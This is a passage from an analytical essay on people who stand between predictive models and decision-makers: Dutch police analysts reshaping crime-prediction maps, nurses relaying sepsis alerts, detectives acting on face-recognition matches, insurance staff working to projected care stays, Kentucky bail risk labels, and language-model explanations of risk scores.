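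The analysts hid their choices partly on purpose. "We should keep these choices away from police management," Rick told a department meeting, arguing that the managers needed only a clear recommendation. He seems to have wanted to spare them detail they had shown no interest in. The managers kept their formal authority and could have asked to see the map in any week.

Meanwhile, patrol officers were coming to think more highly of the algorithm. In interviews with Waardenburg and her co-authors for the 2018 paper, one officer called CAS a monster of a machine because it included so many variables. Another wondered whether burglars were really so predictable, but thought he should leave the question to people who understood it. He also regarded the neighbourhood officer's view as subjective compared with the data, although the recommendations he called data by then included Louisa's guess about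 what would bore him.

A briefing in June 2018 shows how this could silence a useful objection. CAS had predicted a high level of nuisance, and Louisa had searched the police databases for a suspect who might be linked to it and added him to the slide. Some patrol officers objected that the man was a much tougher criminal and that watching him for mere nuisance was ridiculous. The commander overruled them, saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link. The others accepted this and the briefing ended.

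We don't know whether the patrol officers were right about the man, but they had relevant knowledge and were questioning Louisa's addition, not the model's prediction. If the slide had shown that Louisa added him, the commander could have asked her why. Only six of the interviews for the 2018 paper were with police officers, so it is weak evidence for how common such beliefs were across the force. It is better evidence that the beliefs could persist at a station where the intelligence officers themselves had lost faith in the model.

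### Selection, annotation and substitution

The officers altered what reached the managers in ways that call for different safeguards. *Selection* means passing on only part of the output. Everything the reviewer reads then comes from the system, but she may misjudge the output as a whole. *Annotation* means adding information that the system didn't supply. *Substitution* means replacing the output with the intermediary's own judgement, which the reviewer believes is the system's.

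| | At the station | What a manager would need in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Officers passed on 5 of about 28 timeframes | The full list of predictions |
| Annotation | Louisa added a suspect to a nuisance prediction | A note of who added him and why |
| Substitution | Officers presented their own analysis | The original map and the source of the advice |

Analysts can do all of these well or badly. A good analyst selects what matters, and an annotation about broken locks may be the most useful line on the page. But an unmarked annotation looks like the model's output. Heavy selection can also come close to substitution. If an officer decides that the real problem is in one neighbourhood and then picks the only two predictions out of 56 that fall there, the slide conveys the officer's message even though every line on it comes from the model.

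The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon described part of this process in *Organizations* (1958). They used the term *uncertainty absorption* for drawing conclusions from evidence and then passing on only the conclusions. The recipient can hardly check them and has to rely mainly on her trust in the sender. People who absorb a lot of uncertainty therefore gain influence, whatever their rank.

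This fits the intelligence officers' rise from the back office, and it also applies to the steps before and after their work. Suppose CAS gives a square a 12% chance of burglary. The software colours the square red, an officer types "burglary, Monday afternoon" and the name of the neighbourhood, and a manager orders a team to go there. The order sounds much more certain than 12%, although nobody has learned anything new about the square.

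Uncertainty absorption doesn't fully describe what happened, because the recipient ordinarily knows whose conclusion she is reading. A manager who knows that Wendy wrote the advice can consider how often Wendy has been right. If the manager thinks the advice comes from CAS, she may be relying on the reputation of a system that had no part in it.

The managers' trust in the officers was hard to separate from their trust in CAS. The commander at the briefing appealed to the intelligence department, which could suggest that managers trusted the officers and cared little about CAS. But a manager called Harry told Waardenburg that he expected the recommendations to be worth following because people who knew about CAS had thought about them. His confidence in the officers rested partly on the belief that they understood the model, which they had tried and failed to do. Harry also credited CAS itself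 with giving direction to police work, at a time when the officers had largely set it aside.

### Whether the analysts improved the decisions

The intelligence officers' changes can be defended well. Waardenburg and colleagues report that the map regularly showed whole districts covered in hotspots and that CAS predicted thefts from cars in places where cars weren't allowed. An officer who removes such a prediction saves a patrol a pointless trip. If the officers were right about the start times of burglaries, they had found a systematic flaw that the model's builders had missed or accepted. The police had also never meant the map to be final. Website voor de politie's *3 misverstanden over predictive policing*, an article for police professionals, presents the predictions as information for steering police work and warns against letting them set patrol routes directly.

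On this view, the intelligence officers gave the station effective human review after all. They knew the area, had access to more data than the model did, and were willing to disagree with it. They were much better reviewers than managers looking at their phones.

That may well be true, but it has not been shown. The lead data scientist disputed the car example, answering that the place really was a parking area, and the thesis doesn't settle who was right. More importantly, the officers judged predictions by whether they made sense, which removes surprising but correct predictions along with absurd ones. To tell whether the filter helped, someone would have had to record the 23 or so timeframes the officers dropped each week and compare the number of crimes that followed in them with the number in the five they kept. Waardenburg doesn't report that anyone at the station did this.

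Keeping the corrections quiet also made them less useful. The managers heard only sensible advice and concluded that the system worked. If they had known how many predictions the officers were throwing away, they could have asked whether CAS was worth having. The data scientists had rejected the objections they received, and with no further contact they were unlikely to learn of others, so the same faults remained at every other station that used CAS.

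Even if every change was an improvement, the second premise still fails, because the managers were reviewing the officers' conclusions but believed they were reviewing the model's predictions.

As managers started using the interpreted predictions, burglaries at the station fell by 47% from the year before, and the station won a national award for the largest reduction. The managers took this as proof that the system worked, and in internal messages they gave much of the credit to the learning algorithm.

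The figure can't support that conclusion. Waardenburg points out that burglary may have declined for other reasons, such as criminals moving to cybercrime. A station that wins an award for the largest fall in the country is also likely to have had an unusually bad year followed by an unusually good one, in which case some of the fall would have happened whatever the police did.

Even if better-directed patrols did prevent many of the burglaries, the fall wouldn't show that either the model or the officers' changes worked. The patrols were following a handful of predictions that the officers had chosen and to which they had added suspects and explanations. The fall might be due to CAS, the officers' selection, the names of suspects, or managers paying more attention to burglary. To separate these explanations, the police could have assigned weeks at random to the unedited map, the officers'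 advice or ordinary patrols, and compared the results.

### The end of the system

The Dutch police have since given up CAS. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, gives 1 December 2025 as the start of the phase-out. According to the ANP news agency's *Politie gestopt met algoritme dat criminaliteit voorspelde*, the police said the system had no clear goals or measurable criteria for success, which left its operational value uncertain. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit had found that CAS failed to meet basic requirements. It warned that the predictions were likely to be biased because police had checked some neighbourhoods more intensively in the past.

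By the end, the model was much simpler than the one Waardenburg studied. The police stopped using neighbourhood statistics such as income after 2022. The register describes a model based on the number of incidents of a type of crime in or around a square over 12 weeks and the number of known suspects living nearby. An officer like Fred could have guessed far more easily why a square had turned red.

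In *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the justice minister, David van Weel, answered questions from a member of the lower house in March 2026. He said that CAS results had always concerned an area, never a person, and that the police had always needed further information and a human judgement before acting on them. The first claim is consistent with everything Waardenburg found about the model's output, but it leaves out the suspects whom officers at the station she studied added before the predictions reached a patrol.

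The assurance about human judgement raises a similar problem. Under "human intervention", the register describes how staff at a team's information hub combined the results of CAS with other police information to produce a recommendation. The police thus presented this step, which the intelligence officers carried out, as a safeguard, but in the one station studied closely it was where the model's predictions dropped out. The managers who made the decisions at that station were relying on a lot of human judgement, but they didn't know how much.

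Van Weel also told parliament that CAS had made a positive contribution in several police teams, although its exact value was unclear. Debrauwer and Davidson (2026) write in *Politie-algoritme 'voorspelde' jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* that the system "predicted" crime for years without proof that it worked. Such proof is harder to get when analysts substitute their own advice for the predictions, because a team that reports good or poor results from CAS may have been acting on that advice instead.

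The same difficulty could arise in Heerlen, a Dutch municipality that is using five million euros from the European Union to build a new system for predicting crime and public disorder. According to *KI-Vorhersagemodelle*, a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org, the trial is due to run until spring 2028. Its evaluators will need a record of both what the system predicted and what the staff passed on, or they won't know which they are testing.

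## Human intermediaries in hospitals, investigations and insurance

Hospitals, detectives and insurers also put people between a model and a decision, but under quite different conditions from those at the Dutch police station. The station's managers had little to go on except the intelligence officers' slide, whereas an emergency physician who hears about a risk score over the phone can go and see the patient. What happened at the station may therefore have depended on how little its managers could check and on how free the officers were to depart from the map.

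### Nurses who phone the doctor

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. Doctors need to treat it early, but they have no standard way to diagnose it, and experts who review the same cases often disagree. In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched Sepsis Watch, a model that estimates hourly how likely each adult in the emergency department is to develop sepsis in the next four hours.

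*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital where a nurse from the rapid response team monitors estimates of patients' sepsis risk on an iPad. Patients at high risk appear in red, and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black. The nurse phones the physician in charge about every patient in either group but may not diagnose sepsis or start treatment. The physician, who doesn't see the estimates, decides whether to treat.

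The hospital chose this arrangement because an earlier warning system had failed. That system's pop-ups appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of them. The phone call also kept a confusing number away from the physicians. Patients were marked red when their score passed 60%, but only 20% of those flagged at that threshold had sepsis. A physician who saw "60%" would naturally have thought sepsis more likely than not, which the vaguer "high risk" doesn't imply.

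Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. One nurse described a typical call, in which the nurse tells the physician that a patient has come up as high risk, mentions the patient's cough and the tests and antibiotics already ordered, and asks whether the physician is thinking of sepsis. A physician who takes this call can tell what came from the model and what came from the patient's chart, whereas at the Dutch station both would have arrived as one recommendation.

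The nurses started reading charts before calling so that they could answer the physicians' questions, although the designers hadn't asked them to. But they worked from another part of the hospital, never examined the patients, and relied most on the emergency staff's notes. A call could therefore tell a physician little that her own team didn't know. One physician complained that every call disrupted the work and that calls with no new information were even less helpful.

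The score had a similar weakness. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, by Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, reports that the model's inputs include things clinicians do when they already suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics or measuring blood lactate. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues that ordering blood cultures would reliably bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. If so, the call partly reflected her own suspicion. The team included these inputs because they made the predictions more accurate, but they also made the score less useful as a second opinion.

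The nurses rarely challenged a physician's answer. Calling senior emergency doctors reversed the hospital's usual chain of command, and Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* quotes a nurse who could hardly believe the plan. Another nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that the nurse didn't argue if a physician wasn't worried about sepsis, because the physician knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a computer screen. This division of labour is reasonable, but it also means that a physician who wrongly dismissed an alert would probably hear no objection.

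The nurses did exercise discretion over when to call. Some waited until the chart held enough information for them to feel confident. The nurses also avoided calling just before shift changes and grouped several patients into one conversation, and Hao reports that they settled on a single call a day. Sandhu and colleagues mention grouped calls but no daily limit. The difference matters because patients who developed sepsis at Duke did so on average about two hours after admission, and a daily call would come too late for many of them.

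Physicians can't see this kind of delay. One physician recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch, and didn't know how they had been missed. The model may have scored them too low, or a nurse may have been waiting for a better moment to call. Each cause would need a different remedy, and the physician had no way to tell which had occurred.

Even so, these physicians had far more control than the Dutch managers. They could examine the patient, which gave them evidence that neither the model nor the nurse had, and they knew the warning came from a computer. The evidence is favourable partly because some of it comes from the system's developers. Sendak and colleagues built the system they describe, and four of the 15 people whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped to design it. Interviews also can't establish whether the physicians made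 better decisions. Hao mentions anecdotal reports of far fewer deaths, but in 2024 a rival team noted that Duke had still published no results for patients.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied a model called COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. Nurses decided whether to tell the physician about each alert, and they passed on about 55% of them. In the five months after the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that the researchers expected from earlier trends. The study had no control group, and the improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, so it is uncertain how much the nurses contributed to it.

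The study does suggest how much a nurse's mistake might delay treatment. For an 80-year-old man with a particular medical history, the researchers estimated 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics if the nurse answered the alert with "Will Notify MD Immediately", and 14.5 hours if the nurse chose "No Infection Suspected". All the patients in this comparison turned out to have sepsis, so the second answer was wrong. Some of the gap must reflect how obvious the illness was, since a clear case prompts both a quick call and quick treatment. But a physician can't overrule a nurse's decision not to call if she doesn't know about it.

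Neither study describes an intermediary who has examined the patient and thinks the alert is wrong. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, described such a case to Scientific American (*AI enters the exam room*, 2026). A sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and the fluid might have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead.

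This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. If it is accurate, the physician made a better decision because a nurse had looked at the patient and said what he saw. But the physician overheard the objection only by chance. Under the protocol, the warning had become an order, and the charge nurse saw Hart's evidence as disobedience.

### From a list of lookalikes to an arrest

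A face-recognition search starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera. Software compares it with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. In a training outline for lawyers, Courthouse Libraries BC lists two further steps, in which one person reviews the candidates and another verifies the choice. It suggests lawyers ask whether the second reviewer knew the first reviewer's decision. If so, the second reviewer may have done little more than agree with the first.

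The detective who asked for the search then receives a name as an "investigative lead", which is supposed to be only a reason to investigate someone. The detective is the reviewer, and the examiner who ran the search is the intermediary. In many cases a judge is a later reviewer, who must approve an arrest warrant and depends on what the detective writes.

Robert Dillon's arrest shows how a weak result can seem stronger as people pass it on. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. They asked the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office for help, and its facial recognition search identified Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) describes the result as a 93% match. Police arrested Dillon at home in August 2024, nine months after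 the incident.

Dillon has since sued. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on his behalf in July, alleges that the software only listed him among possible matches. It also alleges that the investigating officer treated this as a near-certain identification, skipped routine steps that would have cleared Dillon at once, and left important evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are true, the judge could have refused the warrant but was given no reason to, and so was in the same position as Nadia, the careful manager who reads only what her analyst includes.

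A figure like 93% makes such a mistake easier to make. A similarity score measures how alike two pictures are, not the chance that they show the same man. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 would score 93 or more against the restaurant's footage. A database of ten million faces would then contain about 100 such strangers, and it might not contain the culprit. To interpret the score, a detective would need to know the size of the database and how many other people scored nearly as high, and the phrase "a 93% match" leaves out both.

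Police departments have rules against treating a facial recognition match as proof. The Orlando Police Department's policy, quoted in Right on Crime's *When Technology Gets It Wrong*, requires officers to make their own determination of identity and forbids them to treat a result as a positive identification or as probable cause for an arrest. The policy clearly and rightly leaves the decision to the officer, but it doesn't explain how to determine identity, and the most obvious way is to compare the two photographs.

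A detective's comparison of the two photographs is a much weaker check than it seems. The software picked the candidate out of a huge number of faces because he looked like the suspect, so the detective will see a resemblance whether or not the pictures show the same person. Garvie (2023), who argues that face recognition is often an investigative lead "only on paper", describes the wrongful arrest of Nijeer Parks. After the software's match, the detective, who hadn't witnessed the crime, did nothing more than compare the suspect's photograph with Parks's mugshot.

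Something similar seems to have happened more recently to Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who had never been to Maryland. ACLU of Maryland (2026) writes in a letter about her case that a corporate investigator gave a detective in Prince George's County a lead based on an incorrect face-recognition result. She spent months in jail before the authorities dropped the charges in Prince George's and two other counties. According to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, the only confirmation police obtained was an officer's visual comparison.

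Showing the candidate to a witness doesn't solve the problem either. In a photo line-up, the witness sees the suspect among "fillers", people whom the police know to be innocent. If software chose the suspect because he looks like the culprit, and the fillers look less like the culprit, the witness will tend to pick the suspect. The ACLU of Georgia counts at least seven wrongful arrests that followed line-ups of this kind. Witnesses are fallible to begin with. Courthouse Libraries BC cites field studies covering 6,734 cases, in which witnesses chose a filler in 24% of identifications or attempts.

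A line-up can also hide the software's part in an arrest, because the case file then contains an eyewitness identification. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that after Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, the police chief said the software had done what it was designed to do and blamed the line-up. He had a point, since the software is meant to find similar faces, but for the same reason a line-up built around its result can't confirm that result.

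Iain Gould, the solicitor for a British man called Alvi Choudhury, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (2026) that the officers who reviewed the match had noticed only that both men were of Asian appearance. The database photograph was more than four years older than the crime. According to Gould, the officers who came to interview Choudhury quickly realised the mistake when they saw him in person, but he was already under arrest.

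Most of these accounts come from lawyers or supporters of people whom police wrongly arrested, and no one files a complaint when a detective checks a lead and drops it. The accounts therefore can't be used to estimate how often detectives rely too much on a match. But the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found police ignoring investigative standards after matches, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to a few careless officers.

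### A predicted length of stay

Nobody seems to have forced the detectives in these arrests to follow the software. The dispute over naviHealth, which manages care for the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, is largely about pressure on the intermediaries.

Many older Americans have private Medicare Advantage insurance, which covers a stay in a rehabilitation facility after hospital if the patient needs it. naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that projects how long the patient will need this care. The company's clinical staff work with the projection, and the insurer decides how long to pay. The patient's doctors may think more time is necessary, but they don't make the coverage decision.

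According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health-news site STAT found internal documents in which managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. On a 20-day projection, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to the average of many patients, an employee could still allow one patient extra days, but would have to shorten another's stay to meet the goal.

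A target for keeping hospital stays close to their projected length puts pressure on employees and also makes the model's accuracy harder to judge. Patients with the same projection recover at different speeds, so stays based on each patient's condition would vary a lot around the projected figure, though their average might still match it if the model was good. Once employees have a reason to make stays match the projections, a match is only weak evidence that the model is accurate. A manager looking at the figures could conclude that the projections are accurate when staff have simply followed them.

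UnitedHealth responds that the tool doesn't decide anything. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a report by Becker's, a spokesperson describes it as a guide that helps the company inform families and care providers about what a patient may need. The spokesperson says coverage decisions follow the federal Medicare agency's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The company says the lawsuit over the tool has no merit.

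The plaintiffs, who include families of deceased patients, sued in November 2023. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they argue that they paid premiums for a promised claims review and that the company substituted nH Predict for it. The insurer allegedly replaced human judgement with the model's, which is the reverse of the substitution at the Dutch station.

Both sides could be partly right. Employees may have made every coverage decision, as the company's account implies, and still have had little room to depart from the tool's projection. Useful evidence would include how often patients got a longer stay than the tool projected when their records clearly supported one, and what happened to employees who missed the target.

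Some of that evidence may come out in court. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims against UnitedHealth but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). According to Law360's page on *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the documents include records on whether UnitedHealth designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement.

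The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September 2026 to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. In August, the company asked to amend its defence, and the plaintiffs objected that this was only weeks before the deadline. The motions on whether the case can proceed as a class action were still to come, and the court had not ruled on whether the tool in effect decided claims.

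### When an intermediary gives the decider more control

An intermediary helps most when she has evidence about the case that the model didn't use. Suppose Sepsis Watch has marked 100 patients red, 20 of whom have sepsis, and a nurse who looks into each case is worried about 16 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80. (The nurse's figures are invented.) Half of the 32 patients who worry her have sepsis, compared with 4 of the other 68, or 6%. With her opinion as well as the alert, a physician has a much better idea of whom to see first.

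If the nurse only looks again at what the model has already taken into account, her worry may add nothing, in which case 20% of the patients in each group will have sepsis. The detective comparing two photographs is in nearly the same position. He is more confident because he feels he has checked the match, but he has only tested the resemblance that the software had already selected for. A receipt or phone record that placed Dillon at home would have been far more useful than another look at his face.

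The evidence should also be new to the person who decides. The Duke nurses read notes that the model doesn't seem to have used, but the physicians' own colleagues had written those notes. The nurses' calls mainly drew the physicians' attention to patients, which is valuable in a busy department but isn't a second opinion. Hart, by contrast, had seen a catheter that the charge nurse wasn't taking into account.

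In the invented example, if the nurse called only about the patients who worried her, the physician would hear about 32 patients instead of 100. That would save a lot of time, but the physician would not hear about four patients with sepsis. Nurses at Duke originally had to call about every red patient. After the interviews, the team let them skip the call if the physicians had already clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. This exception is sensible because the physician has already considered those patients. The San Diego nurses had wider discretion, and the Dutch officers had unlimited discretion.

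So an intermediary needs to be free to disagree with the output, but doesn't need to be free to withhold it from the reviewer. Hart should be able to object to an alert and be sure that a physician will hear about both the alert and the catheter. An employee with a 1% target, by contrast, may know the patient's records thoroughly and be certain that the projection is wrong, yet have good reason not to tell whoever makes the final decision.

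The reviewer must also be able to tell the intermediary's additions from the model's output. In a typical call at Duke, the nurse made this clear in a few sentences, without special technology. This is harder when the intermediary doesn't understand the output. Anthony (2021), in *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, spent two years studying four groups in an investment bank and uses the term "black boxing" for trusting an analytical tool without understanding how it works. An analyst who does this can label the tool's result honestly but can't say when to doubt it. Physicians at Duke sometimes asked why a patient was high risk, and the nurses could only answer that the computer had put the patient in that colour. A nurse who admits she doesn't know why still helps the physician, who can then give more weight to her own examination.

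A label that only names the source works poorly. A detective who reads "investigative lead" knows that the result isn't proof, but also needs the other candidates, the age of the photograph and any doubts the examiner had. If the examiner sends only the best match, the detective can't tell whether the runner-up was almost as similar and lived two streets from the crime.

Much of this work goes unrecorded. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins call what the Duke nurses did "repair work" because the nurses had to mend working relationships that the new system had disrupted. They argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue this work. A hospital that thinks the nurse only reads out a colour might replace her with an automatic message and lose the chart reading she does without being asked.

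Records also let an organisation check how well its intermediaries perform. In San Diego, the software prompted nurses to give a reason when they responded to an alert, and they did so for all but about 6% of alerts. The hospital could therefore review the patients in whom a nurse had suspected no infection and count how many had sepsis.

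## Labels, thresholds and machine-written explanations

If a hospital relayed scores to physicians through an automatic message instead of nurses, there would still be an intermediary. Someone would have written the rule that determines which patients the message covers and how it labels them, and physicians would read that label instead of the score. Unlike a nurse's or analyst's judgment, the rule would apply the same way to every case.

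### From a probability to a word

Suppose the agency in the running example replaces its analyst with software. The model gives each referral a probability of harm. The screen shows green and "low risk" below 10%, amber and "moderate risk" from 10% to just under 30%, and red and "high risk" at 30% or above. Another setting assigns an action to each colour, such as "investigate" for red. The manager therefore sees a single message that combines a statistical estimate, somebody's choice of cut-offs, and somebody's judgement about what the agency should do.

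Two families are referred, the Hills with a score of 31% and the Wards with a score of 88%. Both referrals appear in red with the same wording. A third, at 29%, appears in amber, although its score is much closer to the Hills' than the Wards' score is.

If the manager sees only the label, her best estimate for either family is the average for flagged cases, which was 60% in the running example. Suppose a health visitor who has just seen the children reports no concerns, and that such a report is half as likely for a child who will come to harm as for one who won't. If the manager saw the scores, she could work out that the Hills' risk falls from 31% to 18% and the Wards' from 88% to 79%, and she would drop the Hills' case and investigate the Wards'. With only the label, she would put both at 43% and investigate both, even though she had good reason to override the flag on the Hills.

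The label also makes it harder to decide whom to visit first. In the running example, the 125 referrals with the highest scores included 100 children who would come to harm. If the manager can investigate only half of the 250 flagged families, choosing by score would reach those 100 children, while choosing at random among families with the same label would reach about 75.

A word like "high" doesn't show how likely the outcome is, and could mean 30% in one office and 3% in another. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a randomised study by Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues using invented patients, found that absolute predictions improved clinicians' prognoses more than predictions relative to a reference point did. But the better prognoses didn't change the clinicians' main decisions about palliative care and advance care planning. A number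 can also mislead, as at Duke, where 60% meant a one-in-five chance of sepsis.

### Who draws the lines

In Kentucky, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home before trial or must first post bail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, who couldn't pay the $7,500 bail a judge set in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

From March 2011 to June 2013, pretrial officers, who are court employees, scored defendants with twelve yes-or-no questions. The points came from a statistical model of who missed court or was arrested again. A pending case counted for 7 points, for example, and a past felony conviction for 1. The officer converted the total into a label of "low" (0 to 5), "moderate" (6 to 13) or "high" (14 to 24). The judge heard the label over the phone, without the total, and decided within a few minutes.

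A hypothetical defendant with a pending case (7 points), no verified local address (2), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and a felony conviction (1) would score 14, which is high risk. Without the felony conviction, he would be a moderate risk. The state revised the table on 18 March 2011, changing several of the weights and raising the threshold for "high" from 13 to 14. Under the old table he would have scored 10 or 11, so he would have been a moderate risk on 17 March and a high risk the next day. A judge who heard both labels couldn't have told from the labels alone whether the defendant's circumstances or the scoring table had changed.

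Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reconstructed the totals the judges never heard. Judges released fewer defendants without money bail as the total rose from 0 to 5, but treated defendants with totals from 6 to 13 much alike. Albright says this is likely because a clean record is obvious even in a short phone call, whereas a judge who hears of several risk factors can't easily tell a 6 from a 13.

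In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for all defendants labelled low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those labelled high risk. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. A recommendation matching that rate would have covered only scores below 4. The points table did not require a cut-off of 14. Legislators chose it because they wanted fewer people in jail.

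### What a recommendation adds to a score

The Kentucky law allows an unusual test because the recommendation was new but the scoring method stayed the same. If recommendations only inform judges, this one should have had no effect, since the labels were already available. Albright proposes that a recommendation also changes the consequences a judge faces for a mistake.

In her model, a judge worries about blame. If a defendant goes home without money bail and commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If he stays in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved. Let *m* be the probability that he misbehaves if released without money bail, *M* the cost to the judge if he does, *d* the probability that money bail keeps him in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of jailing him. She sets money bail when

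*m* × *M* > *d* × *D*.

Suppose *d* is 0.5, *D* is 1 and *M* is 4. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk is above 12.5%. If the recommendation lets her share the blame with the legislature, so that *M* falls to 2, her threshold rises to 25%. A defendant with a 20% risk is now released without money bail, although the judge has learned nothing new about him.

Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31% to about 46%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. But the law also required judges to consider the risk labels, which had been optional before, so some of the increase could have come from judges using the labels for the first time.

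To separate the two, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14. Before the law, those just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it, partly because of the label and partly because fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The recommendation could account for the extra 6.2 points, a large difference given that only 16% of defendants who scored 14 avoided money bail.

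The line between "low" and "moderate" provided a check, because the label changed there but the recommendation didn't. The gap at that line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates the effect of the recommendation at 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% for cases near the line.

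Her simplest result, and perhaps her most convincing, concerns defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. The judge could already see this, so the label "low risk" added no information. These defendants' rate of release without money bail still rose by 14 or 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The range of 4.6 to 6.2 understates the uncertainty in the estimates near the cut-off, because it doesn't include sampling error and Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. Her explanation is less certain than the effect. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Some may have thought that the legislature had the right to set bail policy. Either could produce the same pattern even if judges didn't fear blame. In a separate abstract of the paper, Albright says more broadly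 that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions".

Some evidence suggests that blame matters. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct before trial hardly changed. But a judge who wants to look tough before an election might detain more people whatever the software recommends.

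The Kentucky judges kept a good deal of control. Even after the law took effect, they set money bail for about half of the defendants for whom the law recommended none. A brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found little or no effect on incarceration rates and enormous variation in how closely judges followed the recommendations (American Constitution Society, 2018). The legislature influenced many bail decisions without deciding them, and it did so openly, so judges who disagreed with the cut-off knew who had set it.

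### Faithful and persuasive explanations

A written explanation could restore some of the information that a label removes. Hospitals have begun to experiment with using language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write such explanations. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) used them to turn risk estimates for intensive-care patients into guidance for clinicians. The language model explains another model's prediction, a task that the Dutch police gave to their intelligence officers.

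The raw material often comes from a method called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the facts that went into it:

prediction = baseline + contribution of fact 1 + contribution of fact 2 + …

For the Ward family, the baseline might be 20%. Earlier referrals might add 40 points, a parent's recent arrest 18 and everything else 10, for a total of 88%. A language model could write that the risk is high mainly because of the earlier referrals and the arrest. That explanation is *faithful* because it correctly reports what raised the score.

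It could also write that young children left alone at night in an unstable home are in serious danger. This might be true and might persuade the manager more, even if the model had no information about where the parents were at night. She would have a reason to worry about the Wards, but she still wouldn't know why the model gave them 88%.

A faithful explanation can be useful because it fails to persuade. One image classifier recognised wolves by the snow around them. A faithful explanation of its output would mention the snow, and most readers would immediately stop trusting the classifier. An explanation that mentioned the animal's long muzzle would sound more convincing but hide the fault.

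Developers can make unfaithful explanations less likely. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* describes a language model that explains another model's predictions of which surgical patients will need more pain relief. The language model received only the probabilities and the SHAP contributions, and its instructions forbade new diagnoses, treatment advice and claims about causes. A rule like that would have kept Louisa's suspect off the slide. But it works only if a separate model makes the prediction. When one language model produces both the prediction and the explanation, the reader has no independent record of the reasons to compare with the explanation.

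Even a faithful, well-written explanation may not help anyone decide. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, written in a style previously rated highly for plausibility and clarity. The explanations didn't improve readers' accuracy on any of five tasks. On one task, judging how far off a forecast was likely to be, readers were right 42% of the time with the figures alone and 39% with the explanation added. When the inputs were abnormal, the explanations made readers less likely to flag an unreliable forecast. The readers were language models, however, so the study is only a reason to look at how people behave.

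### When the prediction behind the prose is wrong

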